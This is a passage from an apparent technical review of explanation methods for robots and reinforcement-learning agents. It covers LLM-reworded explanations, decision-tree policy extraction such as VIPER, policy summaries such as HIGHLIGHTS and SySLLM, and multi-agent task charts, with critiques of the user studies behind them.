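A stricter method uses the language model only for rewording. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) start with rules for drawing conclusions and an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations. They recorded 18 runs in which a robot and a person inspected 12 drive cases. For each run, they noted the number of tasks, the total time and how often the robot was unsure and left a case to the person.

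Rules then compare the runs in pairs and classify each run as typical or atypical. A value counts as typical if it lies in the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the runs, and a run is typical if all three of its values are. An existing program writes out the results in full, with one stiff clause per fact. The language model must shorten and simplify this text without changing its meaning.

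At the most detailed setting, the average account shrank from 1,789 words to 132, which cuts listening time from 12 minutes to less than one at 150 words a minute. The texts also became much easier to read by a standard formula, except for one 4,876-word account that was reduced to 941 words of bullet points and scored far worse than the original.

The evidence that the meaning survived is weaker. The researchers counted the words in both versions, leaving out common ones such as "and", and calculated how similar the counts were. The averages lay between 0.71 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. But this measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score 1. Since the facts come from a knowledge base, a program could catch such reversals by checking each comparison and number in the new text against it.

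The reply to the objection holds up fairly well. HEXAR produced about a quarter as many false statements as a single model with the same information, and the wheelchair system did better with the robot's records than without them. But none of these three systems had a user study. About 13 of HEXAR's 180 explanations (7%) contained something false, and the researchers could spot the errors because they knew the right answers. A user at home would not know the answers, and might trust the false statements more because most of the others had been right.

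### Long histories and returning users

A robot that works for months collects far more data than any language model can process at once. Wachowiak and colleagues describe one solution, in which the robot stores its logs in a searchable database and the model receives only the entries relevant to the question. This suits questions about a single event, such as where the robot put the keys, better than questions like "How often do you drop things?", because a correct count needs every relevant entry and not just the closest matches.

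Another solution is to summarize in layers. RONAR can combine its narrations of single events into an account of a whole run, and those accounts into an overview of the robot's failures and recoveries. In one example, the account of a run records that the robot failed to put the cup in the sink at 1:45 and succeeded after a person stepped in. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues cite other work on robots' episodic memory, the store of what happened at particular times and places, including a 2025 system by Bärmann and colleagues that arranges a robot's lifelong experience in a hierarchy. They object that the memories in such systems lack a general, modular structure. In any layered summary, a detail left out of a lower layer also cannot appear in a higher one unless the program goes back to the original data.

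A robot that meets the same people again can also remember what it has told them. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) keep a list of facts for each user, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". They estimate the chance that the user still remembers a fact as P = e^(−λt), where t is the time since the robot explained it and λ sets how fast people forget. If λ is 0.1 per week, the chance is about 90% after one week and 67% after four. The robot's next explanation is shorter when the user is more likely to remember.

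In their tests, the best method was to write a full explanation, search the user's list for anything related, and shorten the text only if it found a match. The tests used simulated conversations for a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, with no real users. The method also assumes that people learn what a robot tells them. If a nurse misunderstood the first explanation, the robot would still shorten the next one, even though she needed more detail.

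### What people want to ask

The systems above answer questions that their developers chose. To find out what users would ask, Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person watched four or five short videos of household robots at work, from a set of 15, and read two reports of a robot's day, from a set of 7. They wrote questions for the robot about what they had just seen or read and about its tasks and behavior in general, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question. One of the researchers sorted the 1,893 usable questions into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them.

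Six of the categories are shown here, with an assessment of what a robot would need in order to answer:

| Category | Share | Example | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? | a log entry for that detail |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you do that faster? | a list or model of the robot's skills |
| Assessment of its own work | 10.7% | How easy did you find closing the cupboard? | a measure of success and something to compare it with |
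| Why | 9.8% | Why did you bump into the bed? | the cause, from the component responsible |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? | stored observations |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | a way to work out what the robot would do |

Narrators such as RONAR are well suited to answering questions about what the robot did, the largest category, provided that a key event includes the relevant detail. These questions made up 36% of those asked after written reports but 16% of those asked after videos, since the videos had already shown much of the answer. People with little experience of robots asked more of these questions than experienced people did. A recipient who returns to her office to find a late parcel is in much the same position as the participants who read a report.

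Some questions can lead a language model to make up an answer. For example, participants asked whether the robot had enjoyed the task. A model can easily write that it had, but no log entry would support that answer.

People gave why-questions the second-lowest importance rating, with an average of 3.58 after adjustment for differences between participants and scenes. Research on explanation focuses mainly on these questions, and HEXAR's specialized explainers and the wheelchair system's four checks are both built to answer them. Few of the scenes showed a robot failing, and people might care more about "why" if a robot had broken one of their own plates. The ratings were also fairly close together, with every category averaging above 3.5.

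People most valued questions about possible problems and how the robot makes sure it acts correctly, rating them 4.01. Experienced people asked more of these. A narrator can do little to answer them because it works from what has already happened. HEXAR's causal model comes closest, since it can identify what would have turned a particular failure into a success. But if a robot has never dropped a shirt, users can't learn from its log what it would do after dropping one. That depends on the robot's policy, which in many learned agents is a neural network made up of numerical weights that no user could read.

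## Decision trees as readable policies

One way to make a learned policy readable is to write it as a decision tree. Each inner node tests whether one feature of the state, xⱼ, is above a threshold φ, such as whether the battery is above 20%, and each leaf contains an action. To find out what the agent will do, a reader starts at the top and follows the branch that matches the result of each test until she reaches a leaf.

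Every possible state leads to exactly one leaf, so a tree is a complete policy. Unlike a log, it covers situations that have never come up. A building manager whose robot followed a decision tree could look up what the robot would do in a crowded lobby. If no question in the tree concerned crowds, she would learn that the robot ignores them.

Saulières counts 88 works, published up to 2024, that put an agent's policy into a readable form. Decision trees are the most common form, with 27 works.

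### Controllers, copies and behavior trees

In 10 of those 27 works, the agent learns its policy as a tree and acts on it, so the path to a leaf faithfully explains the action. In the other 17, researchers start with an unreadable policy, usually a neural network, and fit a tree to imitate it.

If the network still controls the agent, the path through the tree explains the tree's choice but not necessarily the network's. The two may choose different actions, or the same action for different reasons, and then the path is no more faithful than the delivery robot's explanation about a crowded corridor. If the developers let the tree control the agent instead, the path is a faithful explanation. Fidelity is the share of states in which an imitating tree and its network choose the same action.

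Despite the similar name, a behavior tree differs from a decision tree, which maps the current state straight to one action. Robot programmers usually write a behavior tree by hand to organize a robot's tasks. Its leaves are actions and checks, each of which returns "success", "failure" or "still running". The inner nodes set the order. A sequence node runs its branches one after another until one fails, and a fallback node tries them until one succeeds. For the parcel, a fallback node could try the corridor first and then the lobby. The tree therefore shows how a robot gets through a job and what it does when a step fails.

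### How VIPER copies a network

A simple way to copy a network is to record what it does and fit a decision tree to the examples, as one would train a classifier. The tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state that the network would never have reached. The recorded examples don't show how to recover from such a state.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that deals with this problem. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, describes it as popular. VIPER works in rounds:

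1. Run the network for several episodes and record the states.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Draw a training set from all the states recorded so far, choosing a state more often if a mistake there would cost more.
4. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard algorithm.
5. Run the new tree, record the states it gets into, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in tests. The idea of letting the copy drive while the original supplies the right answers comes from DAGGER, an older imitation algorithm. VIPER's own contribution is the third step, where the chance of choosing a state is proportional to

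w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the network's own policy, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action available. For the delivery robot in the mail room, with Q-values of 12 for the lobby and 9.5 for the corridor, the weight is 2.5. For networks that learn without Q-values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action. The weight then reflects how improbable the network's least likely action is, which may not match how much return a mistake would lose.

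Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting disagreements is not enough. An agent has 30 steps and earns a reward of 30 if it walks left along a row of states and turns off just before the end. Always going left differs from the best policy in only one step in 30, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Always going right differs from the best policy almost everywhere, yet it earns more than 29 at the other end. The policy that earns nothing therefore has much higher fidelity than the one that earns nearly the full reward.

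The weights also keep the trees smaller, because the tree needs no extra questions for states where any action will do. In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER's needed 7,967.

### Three cart-pole states

Cart-pole is a standard test problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top. The state consists of the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and swing speed. In the version used by Bastani and colleagues, a tree with a single question and two leaves achieved a perfect score.

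An imitating tree with two questions might look like this:

1. Is the pole swinging to the right faster than 30 degrees per second? If so, push right.
2. If not, is the pole leaning to the right? If so, push right. Otherwise, push left.

Pushing the cart toward the side where the pole is falling brings the cart back under it. Here are three states, with made-up actions for the network:

| State | Pole's lean | Pole's swing | Question 1 | Question 2 | Tree | Network |
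|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1° left | 40° per second to the right | yes | not needed | push right | push right |
| B | 2° left | 5° per second to the right | no | no | push left | push left |
| C | 3° right | 120° per second to the left | no | yes | push right | push left |

In state A, the pole leans slightly left but is about to fall to the right, which the tree's first question detects. In state B, the pole is drifting slowly, so the tree chooses its push based on the lean. State C is the mirror image of A, but with a faster swing. The pole still leans right but will pass upright in a fraction of a second and fall to the left. The network pushes left to catch it. The tree has no question about fast swings to the left, so it pushes right and makes the fall worse.

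Suppose one recorded state in 100 is like C and the tree matches the network in all the others, giving it a fidelity of 99%. Suppose also that a wrong push lowers the return by 2 points in an ordinary state, because the next push can correct it, and by 175 points in state C, because the pole falls. In a plain training set, states like C make up 1% of the examples, so a tree can get them wrong and still fit the data well. VIPER's weights raise their share to 175 / (175 + 99 × 2), or about 47%, so a tree that got them wrong would fit the data poorly. But the weights don't help with states that never came up in the recorded runs.

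If the network is the controller, an engineer who reads this tree will wrongly conclude that the network drops the pole in state C, after a hard knock. The opposite error is more dangerous. A tree may contain a sensible rule for a rare state in which the network does something disastrous, and the engineer would then approve the network because of a rule it does not follow. People consult an explanation largely to find out about such rare states, and they can learn little about them from an average over ordinary ones.

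Something similar happened with a simplified version of Pong, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then used a program to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose, and it found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail from that position, although it may fail from others that nobody has found.

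Adding one node repaired the tree, and the program then proved that it never loses. That is a good outcome if the tree will play the game. But if the tree had served only to explain the network, it would have given readers a false account of the position where the two differ.

### Trees that learn from reward

A developer can avoid the problem of imitation by training the tree directly. This is difficult because neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments that each slightly improve the result, whereas a tiny change to a threshold in an ordinary tree usually has no effect and occasionally changes the action completely.

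Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a softer kind of tree. It replaces each yes-or-no answer with a degree between 0 and 1:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here β·x is a weighted sum of all the features, φ is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer changes around it. The state goes down both branches, with weight μ on one and 1 − μ on the other. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the agent's policy is the weighted average of these probabilities across the leaves. Small changes to the weights now cause small changes in behavior, so the tree can learn from reward as a neural network does.

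Such a tree is no easier to read than a small network, since every node mixes all the features and every leaf influences the decision. The researchers therefore discretize it after training. At each node they keep only the feature with the largest weight, rescale the threshold to match, and replace the degree with a yes or no. At each leaf they keep only the most probable action.

Discretizing a node can change what the tree does. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) work through a node with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 on two features, a threshold of 0 and α at 1. If the features are 0.4 and −0.3, the weighted sum is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09 and μ is 0.52, which is barely a yes. The discretized node uses only the first feature and gives a definite yes. If the second feature drops to −0.6, the sum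 becomes −0.06 and the soft node leans toward no, but the discretized node still gives yes. If the features were a pole's lean and its swing, the discretized node would leave out the swing and could make the same mistake as the tree in state C.

Silva and colleagues measured the loss in four tasks. Higher scores are better, and the last column is for an ordinary tree fitted to recorded actions of the best model in each task:

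| Task | Soft tree | Discretized tree | Neural network | Tree fitted to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97.9 | −88.0 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Following wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| Small battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

Discretizing barely reduced performance in cart-pole and reduced it only a little in the wildfire task. In the landing task, it ruined a policy that had outperformed the network. Tambwekar and colleagues cite this work as showing that discretizing need not reduce quality, which is true of cart-pole but not of the lander. The researchers also tried rule lists, trees in which every "yes" leads directly to an action. The best soft rule list scored 11.3 in the StarCraft battles before discretizing and 0.7 after.

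The discretized trees beat the fitted ones in every task, but the fitted trees were trained without VIPER's repeated rounds or weights. The comparison therefore does not show that learning from reward is better than careful imitation.

### Two studies with users

Silva and colleagues also gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a discretized tree, a discretized rule list and a small neural network. For each policy, participants traced five states through it and predicted the action for each state. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7. Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

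The researchers had simplified the network so that people could do the sums by hand. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The advantage of trees is therefore probably larger than the study shows. But the paper reports ratings and times, not how many predictions were right, so it is unclear whether people understood the tree better or only felt that they did.

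Tambwekar and colleagues asked 231 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to predict the actions of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant saw the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, a person's written description of the tree, or a version of that description with simpler wording and indentation.

Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either crashed or reached the finish line. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, rating their confidence each time. Then they repeated the four tasks with the explanation available. The researchers scored each answer by the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, counting it as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong. They then subtracted the first total from the second. Changing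 a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a right one with confidence 0.8 would add 1.4 points.

People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the modified text, and 1.1 more than people with the original text. Compared with the modified text, the combined score was 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program. Yet participants rated the modified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program.

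Participants with little computing experience predicted better with the modified text than with the tree, by about one question in four, so the tree's overall lead probably came from the more experienced participants. The program put off some participants who could not code. One wrote that it made them "second guess" their first choice, and another called it "functionally useless". A developer who expects office workers to use an explanation would do well to offer the text, or at least to test it alongside the tree.

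The tree in this study was the car's actual policy, and the text and the program described that same tree. The results therefore show how well people read a correct explanation, but they don't cover cases where a tree imitates the policy and gets it wrong.

### Adding what an action makes possible

The path to a leaf gives the conditions for an action but not its purpose. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from how people explain that purpose. Thirty participants watched agents play StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behavior. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the game, followed by time, especially what the agent would do later. For example, the agent builds a barracks so that it can train soldiers.

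The method in this paper joins a tree to a causal chain:

1. A small tree imitates the agent, with no more leaves than the agent has actions. The path to the chosen action supplies the conditions.
2. A causal graph shows which variables each action affects and how they lead to reward. A program keeps only those conditions that also lie on the chain from the action to the reward.
3. A neural network trained on recorded games predicts the distal action, the later action that the present one makes possible.

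Suppose a user asks why the agent is training a marine instead of building a barracks. To find the relevant difference, the program moves a value on the tree's path just past its threshold and checks whether the tree would then give "build a barracks" as the action. The program then explains that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, so it is training a marine to make an attack possible, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. An earlier kind of explanation that used only the causal graph would include the units and the goal, but not the number 18 or the attack.

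The answer depends on the tree's fidelity, which varied by task. The small trees predicted the agent's action 97% of the time in cart-pole and StarCraft, 82% in a taxi task, 73% in the landing task and 68% for a simulated walking robot. For the robot, an explanation would start from the wrong action about one time in three. Letting the trees grow without limit raised these figures by less than four points, except in StarCraft, where it lowered fidelity to 86%.

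Ninety people then took part in a user study with three scenarios built in StarCraft II. Each person saw one scenario with video alone, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations, and answered four questions about each. In the first two scenarios, participants had to predict the agent's next action. In the third, they had to build a series of structures together with the agent and choose their own next action.

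| Scenario | Correct with video alone | Correct with causal explanations | Correct with distal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38% | about 50% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than video alone in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the joint task. People's ratings followed much the same pattern. The paper leaves the reason for future research. One possible reason is that an explanation naming the next step comes close to telling a partner what to do. If so, the explanation would be useful in practice, but the result would be weaker evidence that people understood the agent.

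No participant saw the tree without the other two parts, so the study can't show how much the tree contributed. The researchers also drew the causal graphs by hand, which they acknowledge may be impossible for larger problems.

### Following a path and grasping the whole

How much a tree reveals depends on its size. For the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted, the number of leaves follows from the number of nodes, since every question has two branches:

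| Task | Nodes | Leaves | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

If the Atari Pong tree were evenly balanced, no path through it would have more than nine questions. A reader could trace any one state in a minute or two and explain the resulting action. But to learn whether the paddle ever moves away from the ball, the reader would have to go through 385 rules, many of which differ only in one threshold, to find every leaf with that action and work out which states lead there.

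The user studies provide little evidence about this second task. Silva and colleagues showed participants one state at a time. Tambwekar and colleagues used trees at most four levels deep and asked about single moments on the road.

A reader can see the whole policy in a small tree. In the wildfire task, two drones have to stay above two spreading fires. The discretized tree sends a drone only north or west, which works because the simulated fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest. A reader can therefore predict that a drone would not follow a fire spreading the other way, even though no test run included one.

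A program can check trees that are too large for a person to read. Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly for this reason, as their paper's title suggests. In Atari Pong, they computed how far a state can change before the tree's action changes, which took under three seconds for each of five states. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and was still running after an hour for the fifth. But the result holds only for the tree, so it guarantees nothing if a developer then runs the network that the tree imitates.

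Better algorithms may produce smaller trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, do not achieve the best balance of size and performance. Other researchers allow a weighted sum of several features at each node. Saulières describes one such method, from 2022, whose policy has 1.1% as many parameters as the network it imitates. Each node is harder to read, however, because most people can picture a test like "Is the pole leaning right?" but not one like "Is 0.6 times the lean plus 0.5 times the swing above zero?"

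To understand a tree, a person must also understand its features. Many agents receive camera images, and a question about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a person, even when the path through the tree is short. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues first extracted the position and speed of the ball and the paddle from the screen. But they also included the paddle's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, which few players could judge by eye. Saulières describes a similar method by Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), which finds the characters and objects in a game's image and gives the tree their coordinates. If the method locates an object incorrectly, the tree's explanation will contain the same error.

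Decision trees are even harder to read when they describe a team of agents. Among the 17 works on trees that imitate a policy, Saulières found only one that deals with several agents, *MAVIPER*. A manager with one tree for each of five delivery robots could trace what any one of them would do at the lobby door, but she would have to combine all five trees in her head to find out whether the robots would block it.

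## Summaries of what one agent or a team will do

A policy summary is a short selection or description of behavior meant to convey a whole policy. It can be a few video clips, a paragraph of text or a chart of tasks. Unlike a decision tree, a summary leaves out most states, so the user has to guess what the agent would do in them. A building manager with five robots may well accept that if she can read the summary in two minutes. The accuracy of her guesses depends on which behavior the summary includes and how she generalizes from it.

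### Choosing the scenes where most is at stake

In the best-known method, *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), a program picks out moments when the agent's choice matters a great deal and plays them as short clips. It measures the importance of a state s by the gap between the best and worst Q-values there, which *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

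The program runs the agent for many episodes, computes I(s) for the states it passes through, and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a set number. Each clip also includes a few states before and after the important one so that the viewer can follow it. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, I(s) equals the weight VIPER gives a state when it trains a tree.

Here are three states for a delivery robot, with made-up Q-values and a heavy penalty for falling:

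| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor in the lobby | straight on 14, left 13.8, right 13.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Top of the stairs | left 11, right 10, straight on −60 | 71 | 1 |
| Beside the charger, battery low | dock 10, wait 2, drive on 0 | 10 | 8 |

If there is room for only one clip, it will show the robot reaching the stairs and turning left. The last column shows a 2020 variant by Huber and colleagues, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) adopts. This variant ranks the charger, where only one action is good, above the stairs, where the robot can safely turn either way. Neither measure selects the lobby, although the robot may spend most of its day there.

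If a robot passes the same stairs 20 times, a summary of its behavior could contain 20 nearly identical clips. To avoid this, Amir and Amir also tested a version of their method that looks for varied states. People judged agents' capabilities more accurately with the method's summaries than with baseline summaries, and the varied version improved accuracy further.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* objects that important states are not necessarily the ones an agent is aiming for. In a small version of Pac-Man, picking out important states gives moments when Pac-Man is right beside the food or close to a ghost. A viewer sees what he does in those moments but may not learn how he chooses where to go.

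The Q-values are also the agent's own estimates. If the robot never learned that stairs are dangerous, its three values at the top of the stairs will be close together, and the summary will probably leave out the scene the manager most needs to see. The method also cannot show a crowded lobby if the lobby was empty in every recorded run. Saulières describes a 2024 method that deals with this by altering the starting state to produce varied scenes.

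If two good versions of the robot's software turn away from the same stairs and dock at the same charger, their summaries will look alike, which makes it hard for a manager to choose between them. *I Don't Think So* instead builds its clips around states where the two agents would choose different actions.

### How viewers fill in the rest

Two people can watch the same clip of a robot and make different predictions from it. Suppose the robot is carrying one parcel for Room 3 and another for Room 12, and it drives past Room 3 to deliver to Room 12 first. One viewer concludes that the Room 12 parcel was urgent and expects the robot to make detours for urgent parcels anywhere in the building. The other remembers only that the robot drove past Room 3 and expects it to do so again.

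Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied these two ways of generalizing. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner works out which rewards would explain the examples and then predicts the actions that would earn them. In imitation learning, the learner finds the most similar example and copies its action. A program can choose the summary to suit either one. Out of all sets T of k state-action pairs, it looks for the one that maximizes

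ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where π* is the agent's policy, M is the assumed way of generalizing, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a learner of that kind reconstructs from T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

In simulations, a summary usually worked best for the kind of learner it was made for, and a mismatch could greatly reduce a learner's accuracy. In a grid of colored tiles, for example, simulated learners correctly predicted seven or all nine test actions from a matching summary, but one or two from a mismatched one.

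The researchers then asked 147 people to predict the same nine actions. Some saw the colored grid, and others saw bar graphs of six blood measurements and predicted which drugs the agent would give a simulated HIV patient.

| Task | Correct with summary made for imitation | Correct with summary made for inferring rewards | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Colored grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

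In the HIV task, 78% of participants described comparing each case with similar ones in the summary, and only one described inferring the agent's goal. Participants did significantly better with the summary made for imitation, which suited this approach. In the grid task, people's methods varied, and accuracy depended on the method rather than on the type of summary. The 20 people who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying.

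The harm from a mismatch showed up in only one of the two tasks, even though the researchers had picked summaries and test questions for which the simulations predicted a large effect. People also used features that the simulated learners did not have. Some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions explained that it responded only to color. A developer who picks a summary with a simulated user would still have to test it on real users.

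### Text instead of video

Viewers of clips have to interpret the agent's behavior themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to do some of this interpretation. Their program runs the agent for 50 episodes and uses fixed rules to turn every observation and action into a sentence. The language model receives these sentences and a description of the environment, and writes a summary of the agent's strategy. Because the wording changes from one attempt to the next, the program generates ten summaries and measures how similar they are in meaning. It keeps one that is moderately similar to the rest, because the researchers found that the most typical summaries were too general and the least typical too specific.

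They tried this on seven agents in small grid worlds. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of an agent and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. When the students checked the model's points, the average score was 82%. The paper describes invented content as minimal, but the students withheld nearly a fifth of the credit. One point they rejected was that an agent "frequently checks for walls". Two minutes of video may be too little to confirm a true statement about 50 episodes, so some of the points they marked down may be correct.

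The researchers then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One took an efficient route to its target, one could see only the nearest squares, and one acted at random. Participants rated the text higher on every scale, and 75.5% thought it better for understanding the agent's overall behavior.

In the second task, participants read or watched a summary and then picked which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any of the three agents, but for the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident. The task is fairly easy because the agents behave very differently. It also doesn't test whether people can work out an agent's goal, which Towers and colleagues examined in a separate experiment.

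Several participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had only descriptions of what the agent saw and did, without access to its network or Q-values, so any reasons it gave were guesses, though perhaps good ones. Readers may mistake these guesses for the agent's actual reasons, whereas someone who sees a strange turn in a video knows that the reason is missing.

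### What a team adds

Separate summaries have the same drawback as separate trees, because the manager has to combine them herself. For example, if two robots each tend to wait for the other to go first, neither will move. Some tasks need more than one robot, and a clip of one robot standing beside a heavy cabinet doesn't show that it is waiting for a partner. The order of events can also change between runs, because a small delay to one robot alters what the others find when they arrive.

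The number of situations also grows very quickly. A robot described by six yes-or-no facts has 2⁶ = 64 possible states, and three such robots together have 64³ = 262,144.

### Charting the most likely course of a mission

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) starts with a joint policy, which maps the states of all the agents to an action for each. Its main example has a drone and two ground robots on a rescue mission. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and one ground robot, removing an obstacle requires both ground robots, and any robot can fight the fire once the obstacle is gone.

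The user first chooses the yes-or-no facts that matter, in this case whether a robot has detected or completed each task. A program runs the trained team many times, replaces every detailed state with the matching list of facts, and counts how often one list leads to another. These counts give a map of the policy with a probability for each transition. For the rescue mission, the map had only 63 of the 262,144 possible states, but it still had 577 transitions.

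Nobody would want to read such a map, so the program looks for the single most probable path from the start to the end of the mission. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. By giving each step a length of −log(probability), the program turns this into an ordinary search for the shortest route. It then drops everything on the path except completed tasks and draws a chart:

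| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | rescue victim | | fight fire |
| Ground robot 1 | | remove obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | rescue victim | remove obstacle | |

The chart shows who works with whom and in what order, but not how likely the team is to follow that path. Even the most probable path can be improbable. This one has eight states and therefore seven steps, so if each step had a probability of 80%, the team would follow the whole path only 21% of the time. The chart also doesn't show whether another order of tasks is more common overall, as it could be if the team can reach it by several slightly different paths.

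To answer a question such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the program sorts the states on the map into those where the action happens and those where it doesn't, then searches for the shortest combination of facts that separates them. Templates turn the result into a sentence. If the user asks why an action doesn't happen in a particular state, the program compares that state with states where the action does happen and reports what is missing. For "What does the drone do when it detects the victim?", it reports the most frequent relevant action.

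An earlier method for single agents gave poor answers when applied directly to the team. One answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or does not detect the obstacle. This omits the drone's partner and includes two irrelevant tasks. Boggess and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses a list of the agents and facts relevant to each task. A filtered answer from their user study gives the correct condition, which is that robot III rescues the victim when it and either robot I or robot II detect the victim. The filter also makes the program much faster. Without it, the program exceeded its one-hour limit on when-questions in four of nine test cases, whereas with it the slowest case, a warehouse with 19 robots, took four seconds. However, a person has to write the list, and if a team learned an unexpected way of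 helping each other, the filter would probably discard it.

### The study with 116 people

The researchers tested four hypotheses with 116 participants. Each person saw a chart in one trial and an animation of the same path in another, then filtered and unfiltered answers in two more.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People answer more questions correctly with charts than with animations | Supported: 1.8 against 0.9 out of 2 |
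| People rate charts higher than animations | Supported only for completeness, one of seven ratings |
| People answer more questions correctly with filtered than with unfiltered explanations | Supported: 5.2 against 2.3 out of 6 |
| People rate filtered explanations higher | Supported for all seven ratings |

People did twice as well with the charts as with the animations but barely preferred the charts. They rated the animations slightly higher for understanding, reliability and trust. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people enjoy watching robots move.

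The questions suited the charts, though. One was which robots are required to remove an obstacle, which a reader can look up in the chart but a viewer has to catch as it happens. The unfiltered explanations had a more serious disadvantage: they often left out a necessary partner, so a participant who followed one exactly could get the answer wrong. Every group received an explanation, so the study shows that these explanations beat the alternatives but not how much people would have understood without one.

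The significance tests also appear to treat every answer as if it came from a different person. The paper reports 462 and 1,390 degrees of freedom, whereas a paired test on 116 people would have 115. Treating the answers this way overstates the certainty of the results, although differences this large would probably still be significant in a stricter analysis.

### When each robot decides for itself

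In many teams, each robot follows its own policy rather than a joint one, based on what it can see nearby, and there may be no common clock to show which robot finished first. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarize what such a team does with a partial order, which records that some tasks come before others and leaves the rest unordered. They draw it as a Hasse diagram, in which each point is a task labeled with the robots that did it, and an arrow leads from a task to one that follows.

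Take a rescue by two robots whose separate records look like this:

- **Drone:** scan the stairs, rescue the victim, fight the fire
- **Ground robot:** clear the rubble, rescue the victim, check the basement

The program goes through the drone's record first and draws three points joined by two arrows. Next, it goes through the ground robot's record and adds a point for the rubble. The rescue already has a point, so the program adds the ground robot's name to it and draws an arrow to it from the rubble. Then it adds the basement after the rescue. Finally, it removes any arrow that the others make unnecessary. For instance, if the ground robot had begun with the rescue, the program would remove the arrow from the start of the mission straight to the rescue, because the route through the stairs already shows that the rescue comes after the start.

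The finished diagram puts the stairs and the rubble before the rescue, and the fire and the basement after it. It leaves the order within each pair open, so it allows 2 × 2 = 4 complete orders. A chart with numbered columns would have to show one of the four, suggesting an order the team may not follow next time.

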